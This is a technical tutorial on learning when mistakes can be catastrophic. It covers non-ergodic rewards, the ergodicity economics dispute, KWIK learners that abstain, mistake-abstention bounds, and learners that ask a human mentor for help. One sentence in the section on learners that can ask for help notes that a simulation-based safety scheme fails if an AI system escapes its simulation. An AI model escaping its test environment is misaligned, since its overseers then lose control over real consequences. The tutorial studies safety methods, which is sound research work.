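The tutorial opens with a robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps, but each trip carries a 1 per cent chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps and has no such risk. The direct route has the higher average, about 89 points per trip compared with 80, but over many trips it almost certainly ends in the robot's destruction.

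The expected value isn't to blame here. The figure of 89 assumes that the robot is still working when the trip begins. Over $n$ trips by the direct route, the expected total reward is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}90\times0.99^k=8{,}910\,\bigl(1-0.99^n\bigr),$$

compared with $80n$ for the safe route. After 22 trips, the totals are 1,767 and 1,760, and after 23 they are 1,839 and 1,840. From the 23rd trip on, expected total reward favours the safe route. The direct route can never earn more than 8,910 points on average, however long the robot is meant to operate. If the robot uses the time it saves to make more trips, the safe route still comes out ahead after about 1,900 time steps.

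The mistake is to compare rewards per trip and ignore the future trips the robot would miss if it were destroyed. In the coin game, however, staking everything does maximise expected total wealth over any number of rounds. The tutorial notes that average-reward reinforcement learning, which maximises the expected reward per step over an endless run, would also stake everything in that game. In the robot example, the same method would choose the safe route, because the direct route's long-run average reward is zero.

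Maximising expected total reward can still lead to risks near the end of a fixed run. The best plan takes the safe route until 11 trips remain and then switches to the direct one, because the robot has few future rewards left to lose. The switch adds a 10 per cent chance of destruction. If the robot would be useful afterwards, or if whatever destroys it could also hurt people in the crowd, the reward has to include those losses.

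Ergodicity is also a poor test of safety. Every robot on the direct route is eventually destroyed, so the average over parallel robots and the average along one robot's run both go to zero. The process is therefore asymptotically ergodic by the tutorial's definition, although it is non-ergodic by the stronger one. Collins gives another example, in which players start with $100 and win $50 or lose $40 on each toss. The average gain is $5 a round, both across players and over time, but 5,433 of his 10,000 simulated players fell below zero at some point in 100 rounds.

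### Three remedies

Baumann and colleagues review three ways to train agents for long-run growth, all of which improve results in the coin game. One method estimates from data how the size of the rewards varies with the total so far, transforms the total so that its changes have roughly constant variance, and rewards the agent for those changes. In the coin game, a logarithm makes the variance exactly constant. The method relies on a record of how rewards accumulate, so it can't account for a fatal outcome absent from the data.

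*Beyond expected value* (Sheng and Baumann, 2025) combines expected reward with an estimate of the long-run growth rate. The estimate is computed by adding up the rewards in a window of $N$ steps and taking the $N$-th root of the total's absolute value, keeping its sign. With a window of ten steps, a total loss of 1,000 becomes about −2 and a loss of a million about −4, so this part of the objective hardly distinguishes a catastrophe from a much smaller loss. The theory also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes permanent destruction.

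The third method makes the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode and learn from the accumulated result. In long episodes, enormous winning streaks are so rare that training almost never includes them, so the average result resembles the typical one. But training would miss a sufficiently rare catastrophe for the same reason.

So far, researchers have tried these methods only in simple environments, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. The tutorial lists several open problems, including how to measure how non-ergodic an environment is.

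### The dispute over ergodicity economics

Peters uses the coin game to argue more broadly that economics wrongly treats expected values as if they described what happens to one person over time. In his view, an expected value averages over copies of that person in "parallel universes". He proposes that people maximise the long-run growth of their wealth, an approach known as ergodicity economics. They would then behave as if they had logarithmic utility when gains and losses are proportional to wealth, and as if they were indifferent to risk when gains and losses are fixed regardless of wealth.

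*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) extends this to other kinds of growth. For each kind in a broad class, Peters and Adamou derive the utility function whose expected value a growth-maximising person would maximise. They say that with any other utility function, "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility" over time.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility theory does not assume ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions over outcomes, including those of a choice that one person makes once, and does not require anyone to receive the average. This answers the charge about parallel universes, since von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the theory from axioms about preferences, not from averages over time or people.

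In simple investment problems, the two theories differ only in how much risk they recommend. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, works through the choice between a safe asset with return $r$ and a risky one with expected return $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$. Growth maximisation puts a share of $(\mu-r)/\sigma^2$ in the risky asset. Expected utility, with a standard family of utility functions, puts in

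$$\frac{\mu-r}{\gamma\sigma^2},$$

where $\gamma$ measures aversion to risk. The two agree for logarithmic utility, which has $\gamma=1$, but someone with $\gamma=4$ would invest only a quarter as much. Toda also complains that ergodicity economics has produced few testable predictions and has nothing to say about someone who earns and spends money along the way.

Peters's approach makes one clear prediction, that people become more cautious when stakes are proportional to wealth. In a Copenhagen experiment, the same participants made 312 choices between gambles with fixed amounts and 312 between gambles with proportional ones. Peters regards the results as support for the prediction. Doctor and colleagues object that only ten choices in each part counted towards payment and that limits on the final sum distorted both parts. They add that proportional gambles are harder to assess, which may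 itself make people more cautious.

A redesigned experiment in 2024 answered some of the criticisms. On a scale where 0 means indifference to risk and 1 means logarithmic utility, participants scored about 0.1 with fixed amounts and about 1 with proportional ones. Collins has reservations about the design but calls the result strong. He also points out that the theory is meant to avoid psychological assumptions, yet the result fits it only if we assume that participants treated the money in the game as their entire wealth.

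The theoretical argument remains unsettled. Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth maximisation "with a new metaphysical justification" in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Peters and Baumann, argue in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* that Ford and Kay assumed a setting with no real uncertainty. Ford and Kay maintain in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* that their criticism remains unanswered.

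Doctor and colleagues also give an example in which maximising growth is plainly a bad idea. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving her with a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies her wealth by 10 each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of multiplying it by $10^{-200{,}000}$, so she has a 99.97 per cent chance of ending with $10 million. The average growth per round, in powers of ten, is −3 for A and −19 for B, so maximising growth means choosing A.

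B would almost certainly be ruinous over 100,000 rounds too, but over three rounds the rule's choice is determined by a collapse that will probably never happen. The choice also depends on how close to zero that collapse would bring her. If the factor were $10^{-20{,}000}$, B's average would be −1 and the rule would pick B, although a collapse of either size would leave her with nothing to spend.

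## Learners that may say "I don't know"

In the last example, the choice between two processes depended on how large an unlikely collapse would be. A learner that never makes a mistake doesn't need to know how bad a mistake would be. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines KWIK learning, in which the learner may decline to answer, but every answer it gives must be accurate.

Suppose an underpass on the way to the hospital often floods. An ambulance can get through water up to some unknown depth and stalls in anything deeper. If the dispatch program sends an ambulance into water that is too deep, the patient dies. If the program abstains, the ambulance takes a longer road, and a mechanic drives an empty vehicle into the water to see whether it gets through.

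In the KWIK protocol, the learner starts with a hypothesis class $H$, a set of rules that might be true. Here $H$ contains one rule for each possible depth limit. An adversary picks the true rule from $H$ and then chooses an input in every round, such as the day's water depth. The learner either answers or abstains. If any answer is more than $\varepsilon$ from the correct output, the whole run fails. If the learner abstains, it sees the correct output, perhaps with some noise. It must keep the probability of a failed run below $\delta$ and the number of abstentions below a limit $B$ that doesn't depend on the length of the run.

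If each mistake incurs a loss of $M$ and each abstention a loss of $c$, a run with $m$ mistakes and $A$ abstentions has a total loss of $mM+cA$. A learner that makes no mistakes and abstains at most $B$ times loses at most $cB$, however large $M$ is. In the games with experts, the learner could discover that an option was dangerous only when it failed, possibly while the learner was using it, whereas the mechanic's test gives the same information without a patient on board.

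### Ruling out hypotheses

When the class is finite and there is no noise, the learner can use what Li and colleagues call the enumeration algorithm. This algorithm keeps a list of the rules that fit everything seen so far, answers if they all agree, and otherwise abstains. The possible depth limits in this run are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 centimetres.

| Day | Depth | Limits still possible | Program's answer | Mechanic's test |
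|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | Abstains | Gets through |
| 2 | 20 | 30, 40, 50 | Gets through | None |
| 3 | 50 | 30, 40, 50 | Abstains | Stalls |
| 4 | 40 | 30, 40 | Abstains | Gets through |

After the fourth day, only the 40-centimetre hypothesis is left, and the program never abstains again. Each abstention rules out at least one hypothesis and never the true one, so the program can abstain at most $|H|-1$ times, which is four here. If the true limit is 10 centimetres, an adversary can force all four abstentions by sending depths of 50, 40, 30 and 20 in that order.

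With 1,000 possible limits, one for each millimetre up to a metre, the program might abstain up to 999 times. The halving algorithm, which predicts what most of the remaining limits predict, never abstains and makes at most nine mistakes.

A learner can also avoid mistakes without assuming anything about the rule, by abstaining the first time it sees each input and memorising the result. Li and colleagues compare this method with enumeration, using the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another always prevents them by being present. Ten patrons can form 1,024 possible groups, so memorising could take 1,024 abstentions. There are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so enumeration needs at most 89 abstentions.

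### Coins and linear functions

KWIK learning also works for some infinite classes. If the rule is the probability that a coin comes up heads, each abstention gives the learner one toss. It abstains until it has seen

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac2\delta$$

tosses, and from then on it reports the average. For an error of at most 0.05 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, it needs 1,060 tosses.

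For linear functions, the learner can often predict the output for inputs it has never seen. Suppose bridges, hills and level crossings each add a fixed but unknown delay to a journey. A route with one of each takes 3 extra minutes, and a route with only a bridge takes 1. A route with a hill and a crossing must then take 2 extra minutes. The learner abstains only when it can't calculate the answer from earlier observations, as with a route that has only a crossing. With $d$ features, this can happen at most $d$ times.

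The bound on abstentions is much larger with noise. Li and colleagues cite one of order $d^3/\varepsilon^4$, up to logarithmic factors. With three features and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 270,000 abstentions, ignoring constants, compared with three without noise.

### Allowing a few mistakes

Some simple classes require many abstentions to learn without mistakes. Suppose the dispatch program misreads exactly one street name out of 10,000. A learner that may make one mistake never needs to abstain, because it can assume that every street name is read correctly until an ambulance goes to the wrong place. If no mistakes are allowed, the learner has to abstain once on each street until it finds the misread one, up to 9,999 times.

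Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, study the cases in between. In their version, the learner sees the truth after every round, including those in which it answers. They prove that a learner that may make $k$ mistakes needs at most

$$(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}$$

abstentions. For 1,000 hypotheses, allowing a single mistake reduces the limit from 999 to 63.

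To see why, take $k=1$ and note that $\sqrt{1{,}000}$ is about 32. For each input, the learner counts how many of the remaining hypotheses predict each label. If the minority has at least 32 members, the learner abstains, and the true label then rules out at least 32 hypotheses. This can happen at most 31 times. If the minority is smaller, the learner answers with the majority. If that answer is wrong, at most 31 hypotheses are left, and enumeration finds the true one with at most 30 more abstentions.

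Sayedi and colleagues point out the similarity to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can be dropped without breaking. With a single egg, one has to go up floor by floor. With two, one can skip floors until the first egg breaks, then use the second to check the floors skipped since the last safe drop. For a building with 1,000 floors, the two-egg method takes about 45 drops.

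Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, give a sharper limit. The total number of mistakes and abstentions is at most the largest $t$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+1}\binom ti\le|H| .$$

They also prove that no deterministic learner can do better when the hypotheses are thresholds, like the depth limits. The table shows both bounds for 1,000 hypotheses.

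| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions (Sayedi and colleagues) | Mistakes plus abstentions (Zhang and Chaudhuri) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 | 63 | 44 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 |
| 4 | 19 | 10 |
| 9 | 19 | 9 |

Reducing the permitted mistakes from nine to four adds only one round to the total, but reducing them from one to zero adds 955. By these limits, a learner that never makes a mistake has the lowest worst-case loss only if the loss from a mistake is more than 956 times the loss from an abstention. If a death counts as a million minutes of waiting, and a detour with a test as 60 minutes, the ratio is about 17,000, so the service should accept the 999 detours.

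The general algorithm of Sayedi and colleagues must check every hypothesis, which is impractical for large classes. They also give a fast method for a class that fits many alarms. Suppose an unknown subset of 30 warning signs is dangerous, and a case is dangerous if it shows any sign in that subset. The learner answers "safe" only if it has already cleared every sign present, and "dangerous" if it recognises a dangerous sign or sees at least two unresolved ones. If it sees just one unresolved sign and no known dangerous one, it abstains. A wrong answer clears at least two signs and an abstention resolves one, so twice the number of mistakes plus the number of abstentions is at most 30. The learner can therefore make up to 15 mistakes, but all of them are false alarms, and it never calls a dangerous case safe. A simple count of mistakes doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

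### Littlestone dimension

The number of hypotheses is a crude measure of difficulty. There are 10,000 possible faulty streets, yet a learner that always answers makes only one mistake. For such learners, the exact measure is the greatest depth of the question trees in Littlestone's theorem, known as the Littlestone dimension. Write $H_{x\to y}$ for the hypotheses that give answer $y$ on input $x$. For a finite class, the dimension is 0 if one hypothesis is left, and otherwise

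$$\mathrm{Ldim}(H)=1+\max_x\min_y\,\mathrm{Ldim}(H_{x\to y}),$$

where $x$ ranges over the inputs on which the hypotheses disagree. The adversary picks the input, and the learner picks its answer so that a mistake leaves the easier of the two remaining classes. The dimension is 2 for the five depth limits, 9 for 1,000 limits and 1 for the faulty street.

Zhang and Chaudhuri extend the definition to a learner that may abstain and has $k$ mistakes left. Their extended dimension $E(H,k)$ counts the rounds with a mistake or an abstention that an adversary can force. For $k\ge1$ and more than one hypothesis,

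$$E(H,k)=1+\max_{x}\max_{y}\,\min\bigl\{E(H_{x\to y},\,k-1),\;E(H_{x\to \bar y},\,k)\bigr\},$$

where $\bar y$ is the opposite answer to $y$. The learner can risk a mistake, which leaves it with $k-1$, or abstain and keep all $k$. With $k=0$ it can only abstain, and the adversary chooses whichever answer leaves the longer game.

The extended dimension can jump abruptly when the learner is allowed one fewer mistake. Suppose the number of streets is unlimited and at most five are faulty. A learner that may make five mistakes never needs to abstain. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that if it may make only four, an adversary can force it to abstain any number of times. If faults can occur anywhere and finding one doesn't help locate the others, abstaining does not remove the need to check every street.

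### A fixed price for abstaining

The results so far assume that some hypothesis is always right. *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (Neu and Zhivotovskiy, 2020) returns to the regret setting, where every expert may sometimes be wrong. The learner incurs a loss of 1 for a mistake and a fixed loss $c<1/2$ for an abstention, and it sees the outcome even when it abstains.

Their algorithm uses the weights from Hedge. If experts with 70 per cent of the total weight predict yes, it abstains with a probability of 60 per cent and otherwise answers yes. If the weight is evenly split, it always abstains. Let $r$ be the share of the weight on experts that turn out to be wrong, which is Hedge's expected loss. The new algorithm's expected loss is

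$$r-(1-2c)\min\{r,\,1-r\} .$$

The saving is largest when the experts are evenly divided. With a learning rate of at most $2(1-2c)$, it pays for the correction that Hoeffding's lemma adds in every round of Hedge's proof. The part of the regret bound that grows with $T$ disappears, leaving

$$\frac{\ln N}{2(1-2c)}$$

for $N$ experts. With ten experts and $c=0.1$, this is 1.4, compared with 107 for Hedge over 10,000 rounds.

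If a mistake has a loss of $M$ and an abstention has a loss of $0.1M$, the bound becomes $1.4M$. The learner's total loss can then exceed the best expert's by at most the equivalent of 1.4 catastrophic mistakes, however long the run, but the best expert may make many such mistakes.

The loss from abstaining can also vary. In a flood, an overwhelmed human dispatcher might do no better than a coin toss, so abstaining would incur half the loss of a mistake. If this happens in 100 of the 10,000 rounds and $c$ is 0.1 in the others, the bound rises to 10.7 with a suitable learning rate. The theory doesn't cover abstentions that incur more than half the loss of a mistake.

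### Unusual inputs among ordinary ones

If the depth limit can be any number, not just a whole number of millimetres, the Littlestone dimension is infinite. An adversary can keep sending depths between the deepest water known to be safe and the shallowest known to be dangerous, so a learner that makes no mistakes has to abstain every time.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that receives two kinds of input. "Clean" inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and an adversary may add any number of others. The learner can't tell them apart. It is penalized for a mistake on any input, but for abstaining only on clean ones.

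For the depth limit, the learner still answers only when all remaining hypotheses agree, so it makes no mistakes. After $n$ clean inputs, the next one can fall in the gap only if it is closer to the true limit than every earlier clean input on its side. All arrival orders of the clean inputs are equally likely, so this happens with probability at most about $2/n$. The expected number of clean abstentions is therefore at most about $2\ln T$, or 18 over 10,000 rounds.

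This works for thresholds because learning that one depth is safe also shows that all shallower depths are safe. If the danger could lie in a tiny range anywhere on the scale, any untested depth might be unsafe. The star number measures this effect. It is the largest number of inputs for which some rule in the class has a rival for each input that disagrees with it on that input and on none of the others. It is 2 for thresholds and infinite for rules whose exceptions form an interval. Goel and colleagues explain that a learner that makes no mistakes can guarantee its rate of clean abstentions goes to zero only if the star number is finite.

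For other classes, Goel and colleagues allow some mistakes and use the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals. If the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs, it can calculate how likely the remaining hypotheses are to label a few random clean inputs in every possible way, and it uses this probability to measure its uncertainty. If the uncertainty would stay high whichever answer is correct, the learner abstains, which is rare on clean inputs. Otherwise, it gives the answer that, if correct, would leave more uncertainty, so a mistake cuts the uncertainty by at least 40 per cent. They obtain at most $d^2\log T$ expected mistakes and $6d$ expected abstentions on clean inputs.

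*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) combines the uncertainty about groups of every size in a single measure, which reduces the limit on mistakes to order $d\log T$, with at most two expected clean abstentions. For $d=1$ and 10,000 rounds, its formula gives a limit of 32 mistakes. Its motivating example is a processor that guesses which branch of a program to run next, where a wrong guess only wastes computing time. Goel and colleagues had in mind medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, for which 32 mistakes could be far too many.

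A learner that doesn't know the clean distribution does much worse. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension, with mistakes and clean abstentions both of order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that for some classes with $d=1$, mistakes and clean abstentions must total at least order $\sqrt T$. In its example, 10,000 rounds are split into about 100 blocks that look alike, only one of which is clean. Each abstention has a 1 per cent chance of falling in the clean block, and each answer has a roughly 0.4 per cent chance of being wrong, so the expected total grows every round whether the learner answers or abstains.

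Blanchard and colleagues then found the exact trade-off when the adversary fixes the injected inputs in advance. For any $\alpha$ from 0 up to 1, a learner can keep its mistakes to order $T^\alpha$ and its abstentions on clean inputs to order $dT^{1-\alpha}$, and for some classes no learner can do better. With $d=1$ and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, it could have 100 of each, or 10 mistakes and 1,000 abstentions. For these classes, a learner that keeps its number of mistakes constant as $T$ grows must abstain on a fixed share of all rounds.

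### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee of no mistakes holds only if the true rule is in the class. Suppose the ambulance also stalls in 30 centimetres of water when the current is strong. The program in the first table has settled on a limit of 40 centimetres, so it would send an ambulance into that water. It no longer abstains, so under the KWIK protocol it receives no more test results that could correct it. Li and colleagues allow wrong answers when the true rule is outside the class, but they still require the limit on abstentions to hold.

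Adding more hypotheses helps only up to a point. In Zhang and Chaudhuri's example, the class has a single rule that may be wrong on one unknown input, and a learner that must make no mistakes can't put any limit on its abstentions, even if it randomises. If the class has 1,000 rules and the best of them may be wrong once, the proven limit on mistakes and abstentions together is 5,437 when the learner may make one mistake and 257 when it may make two. The method in *SafePredict Revision* doesn't need a perfect predictor, but it guarantees a limit only on the long-run error rate among its answers, not on the number of errors.

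Abstaining also has to be harmless. If each detour around the underpass had a 1 per cent chance of killing the patient, 999 detours would cause about ten deaths on average, more than the nine mistakes that halving can make. What the system does when the learner says "I don't know" is a separate decision, and it may not be cautious. Li and colleagues designed KWIK partly for learners that explore. In their route-finding example, the learner provisionally treats an unknown cost as zero so that it will try that road and learn the real cost. This is sensible if the worst outcome is a slow journey, but at the underpass it would mean driving into the water.

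Without the mechanic's test, a learner that makes no mistakes can't learn at all. It answers only when all remaining hypotheses agree, so it learns nothing from its answers and goes on abstaining in the same situations forever. The algorithm of Goel and colleagues for a known distribution doesn't need feedback after an abstention because it learns from its mistakes. If every mistake may be fatal, the learner needs a separate test that is itself safe. We can use an empty ambulance to test how deep the water can safely be, but there is no equivalent test for whether a drug kills patients.

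With noisy tests, the guarantee holds only with probability $1-\delta$, and nothing limits the number of mistakes in a failed run. But a much smaller $\delta$ requires relatively few extra abstentions. In the coin example, reducing it from 1 per cent to one in a million raises the number of abstentions from 1,060 to 2,902. If the first mistake ends the run, the expected loss from mistakes is at most $\delta M$. Setting $\delta=1/M$ keeps this loss to at most 1, and the number of abstentions then grows only with the logarithm of $M$. This calculation assumes independent tests. If the mechanic tests only in still water, more tests won't reveal the danger from the current.

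The margin $\varepsilon$ is harder to shrink. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the learner may report that a procedure never fails when it fails 5 per cent of the time, and this answer counts as accurate under the protocol. If a catastrophe is a million times as bad as a detour, the service needs to know the probability of failure to within about one in a million. The coin formula then requires 2.6 trillion tests. Even showing with 99 per cent confidence that the probability is below one in a million requires 4.6 million tests without a failure, which would take more than 12,000 years at one test a day.

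## Learners that can ask for help

An ambulance service can test a possibly fatal procedure without risking patients by running it in a simulator or asking experts what would happen. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post based on an idea of the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, models this kind of learning. In an exploration phase, the learner may choose catastrophic options, because the consequences occur only in a simulation or in the judgement of human overseers. The learner must then choose one option to use on real cases.

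For each input, every option has a reward $R$ between 0 and 1 and a risk of catastrophe $C$. The payoff is

$$R-\frac C\tau ,$$

where $\tau$ is the risk tolerance. A tolerance of one in a million gives a catastrophe a loss of a million, so $1/\tau$ plays the part of $M$. Standard methods for finding a good option need a number of trials proportional to the square of this range, or about $10^{12}$. If the tenth dispatch procedure fails only when a flood and a power cut coincide, which happens on one day in a million, a simulator that draws ordinary days will hardly ever show the failure.

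Taylor's remedy is to simulate the suspicious days more often. The learner starts with a guess about which inputs make each option catastrophic. The guess must contain a "grain of truth", which means it gives every dangerous input at least $1/a$ of that input's true share of the catastrophes, for a known constant $a$. If the service draws 1 per cent of its simulated days from floods with power cuts, then $a$ is 100, and the failure appears in about one simulation in a hundred.

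The learner then reweights the results to correct for the extra floods. If an option's average penalty $C/\tau$ is $s$, no reweighted penalty can exceed $as$. Capping the penalties at $2a$ therefore changes nothing for options with $s\le2$. For any riskier option, the capped average is still at least 2, more than any reward can offset. The range falls from about $1/\tau$ to about $a$, and the number of trials falls from $10^{12}$ to about 10,000, ignoring constants.

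According to the post, a suitable guess may be very hard to find. If the service has overlooked one kind of accident altogether, no finite $a$ exists and the proof doesn't apply. The model also fails if an AI system can escape from its simulation, because its exploratory mistakes can then have real consequences.

A later version mixes exploration with real use. In each round the learner chooses an option and tosses a biased coin. On heads, the choice isn't carried out, and the learner sees its reward and risk but earns nothing. On tails, the choice takes effect, and the learner earns a payoff that it doesn't see. The probability of heads rises with the risk and reaches 1 when the risk exceeds a set limit, so choices above the limit never take effect. With $K$ options, regret and the number of exploration rounds are both of order $\sqrt{K\ln K}\,T^{5/6}$, with no factor of $1/\tau$. For ten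 options and a million rounds, this expression is about 480,000, or nearly half of all rounds.

However, to set the coin's odds, the learner needs an estimate of each choice's risk that is never too low. The scheme's safety comes entirely from that estimate, and learning improves only the rewards.

### The mentor model

Plaut and colleagues' learner relies on a person instead of a risk estimate. Suppose a dispatch program decides for each emergency call whether to send the service's only doctor. Either choice can be fatal, because this patient or the next one may need the doctor. The program receives $n$ numbers describing the call, such as the patient's age and breathing rate. It can decide by itself or ask an experienced dispatcher, the mentor, and follow her decision.

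The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance that action $y_t$ avoids a catastrophe on input $x_t$, given that none has happened before. The product of these payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, even if the risks in different rounds are related. The learner never sees a payoff and learns only from the mentor's answers, since people can find out whether a patient died but not how likely the death was.

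If $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action on input $x$, the regret is

$$R_T=\ln\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi(x_t))-\ln\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

As before, a regret of 0.01 means the learner has 99 per cent of the comparator's chance of survival. An earlier version of the paper used a weaker standard, subtracting the two probabilities without taking logarithms. If the mentor has a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe per round and the learner a 10 per cent risk, both are almost certain to cause a catastrophe within 10,000 rounds. Their chances of avoiding one therefore differ by less than $10^{-43}$, but the logarithmic regret is 953.

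Plaut and colleagues aim for subconstant regret with a number of queries that grows more slowly than $T$. Asking in every round would make the regret zero, but the learner would never become self-sufficient.

The learner also needs some way to apply an answer to later cases. The paper assumes "local generalization":

$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))\bigr|\le L\,\|x-x'\| .$$

An action the mentor took for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. If a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, she can probably ignore an otherwise identical spot of 3.1 mm.

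### A perfect mentor isn't enough

Even with this assumption, the goal is impossible in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner with an expected $Q$ queries has worst-case regret of at least order

$$L\sqrt{\frac{T}{Q+1}} .$$

If $Q$ grows more slowly than $T$, this has no upper limit, and the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero in the worst case, even if the mentor never causes one.

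The proof uses two actions and a single feature between 0 and 1. The range is divided into $f$ equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is perfectly safe there. The other action's risk of catastrophe peaks at $L/(2f)$ in the middle of the section and falls to zero at the edges. The safe action can therefore switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

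In a section where it has never asked, the learner guesses wrong half the time, and each wrong guess adds an average risk of $L/(4f)$. If most sections are like this, total regret is about

$$\frac T2\cdot\frac L{4f}=\frac{LT}{8f}.$$

If there are as many sections as rounds, each mistake does so little harm that the total is only $L/8$, and if there are fewer sections than queries, the learner can ask once in each section. The proof therefore sets the number of sections to $f=\sqrt{QT}$, which lies between $Q$ and $T$ and gives a regret of about $(L/8)\sqrt{T/Q}$. The table shows the result for $L=1$ and a learner that asks $\sqrt T$ times.

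| Rounds | Queries | Sections | Highest risk from one wrong choice | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 32% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 32,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 2.2% |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 1 million | 1 in 2 million | 0.0004% |

In this construction, the learner makes about 480,000 wrong choices over a million rounds. Each has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, 1 in 126,000 on average, but together they make one almost certain.

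### Limiting both the number and the cost of mistakes

The construction needs more sections as the run gets longer, so the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive result excludes this by assuming that the learner knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and has either finite Littlestone dimension or finite VC dimension $d$. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also be "smooth", meaning that no set of inputs is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a uniform distribution.

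Before the run, the learner replaces the class with a finite list of policies, at least one of which agrees with the mentor on all or nearly all inputs. In each round it queries the mentor with probability $p=1/\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number fixed in advance. After such a query it applies the Hedge update to the whole list, assigning a loss of 1 to every policy that disagrees with the mentor.

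In the other rounds, the learner draws a policy according to Hedge's shares, then searches its memory for the most similar input on which the mentor chose the action that the policy recommends. If the distance between that input and the current one is at most $\varepsilon^{1/n}$, the learner takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and stores the answer. For example, if the policy recommends sending the doctor to a 70-year-old who takes 30 breaths a minute, the program does so without asking only if the mentor has sent the doctor to a very similar patient.

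Count a round as a mistake if the learner's action differs from the mentor's. Hedge keeps the expected number of mistakes to order

$$\frac d\sigma\,\varepsilon T\ln(T+1/\varepsilon).$$

The usual $\sqrt T$ term disappears because the learner can't be wrong in the rounds when it asks at random. The loss it avoids in those rounds offsets Hedge's correction term, as it did for the learner that could abstain for a fixed loss.

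The familiarity check limits the cost of each mistake. The mentor took the same action on an input at most $\varepsilon^{1/n}$ away, so by local generalization the action adds a risk of at most $L\varepsilon^{1/n}$. If the mentor is almost always safe, regret is roughly the number of mistakes times this risk. With $\varepsilon=T^{-2n/(2n+1)}$, the number of mistakes grows like $T^{1/(2n+1)}$, apart from a logarithm, while the risk from each shrinks like $T^{-2/(2n+1)}$. Regret is therefore of order

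$$\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\ln T,$$

which goes to zero. The learner goes on making mistakes forever, but they become harmless faster than they accumulate.

The algorithm needs both parts. Hedge alone would limit the number of mistakes, but any of them could be fatal. The familiarity check alone would allow a small extra risk in every round, and these risks could add up to about 4,000 over a million rounds with two features and $L=1$.

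The learner asks for help at about $\sqrt{T/\varepsilon}$ random times, and also when the recommended action is unfamiliar. If that action matches the mentor's, the input must be more than $\varepsilon^{1/n}$ away from every earlier input of this kind, and only about $1/\varepsilon$ such inputs fit into a region of diameter 1. If the action is wrong, the query prevented a mistake, and Hedge limits how often that happens.

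Plaut and colleagues conclude that any policy class that is learnable when catastrophe is impossible is also learnable when catastrophe is possible, provided that the learner can ask for help. The algorithm doesn't depend on the size of the catastrophe. If a catastrophe has a loss of $M$ and ends the run, the learner's expected extra loss from it is at most $M$ times the regret. For any fixed $M$, this product goes to zero as $T$ grows, whereas the ordinary Hedge bound of $M\sqrt{(T/2)\ln K}$ keeps growing.

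### The bound over a million rounds

The convergence is very slow. The table assumes two features and sets $d$, $L$, $\sigma$, the diameter of the input region and all the constants in the proof to 1.

| Rounds | Share of rounds with a query | Mistakes | Extra risk per mistake | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 56% | 59 | 2.5% | 1.48 |
| $10^6$ | 31% | 220 | 0.4% | 0.88 |
| $10^9$ | 14% | 1,300 | 0.025% | 0.33 |
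| $10^{12}$ | 6.7% | 6,900 | 0.0016% | 0.11 |
| $10^{18}$ | 1.6% | 165,000 | 0.000006% | 0.01 |

Over a million rounds, the program asks about 251,000 questions at random and 63,000 about unfamiliar calls. The bound guarantees only that the program's chance of avoiding catastrophe is at least 42 per cent of the mentor's. A program that asked about every call would have the same chance as the mentor, but with about three times as many questions.

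A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the program safer, but the program asks more questions. At four in a million, the regret over a million rounds falls to 0.11, and the program asks in about three-quarters of all rounds. At one in a million, the lowest value the theorem allows, it asks in every round.

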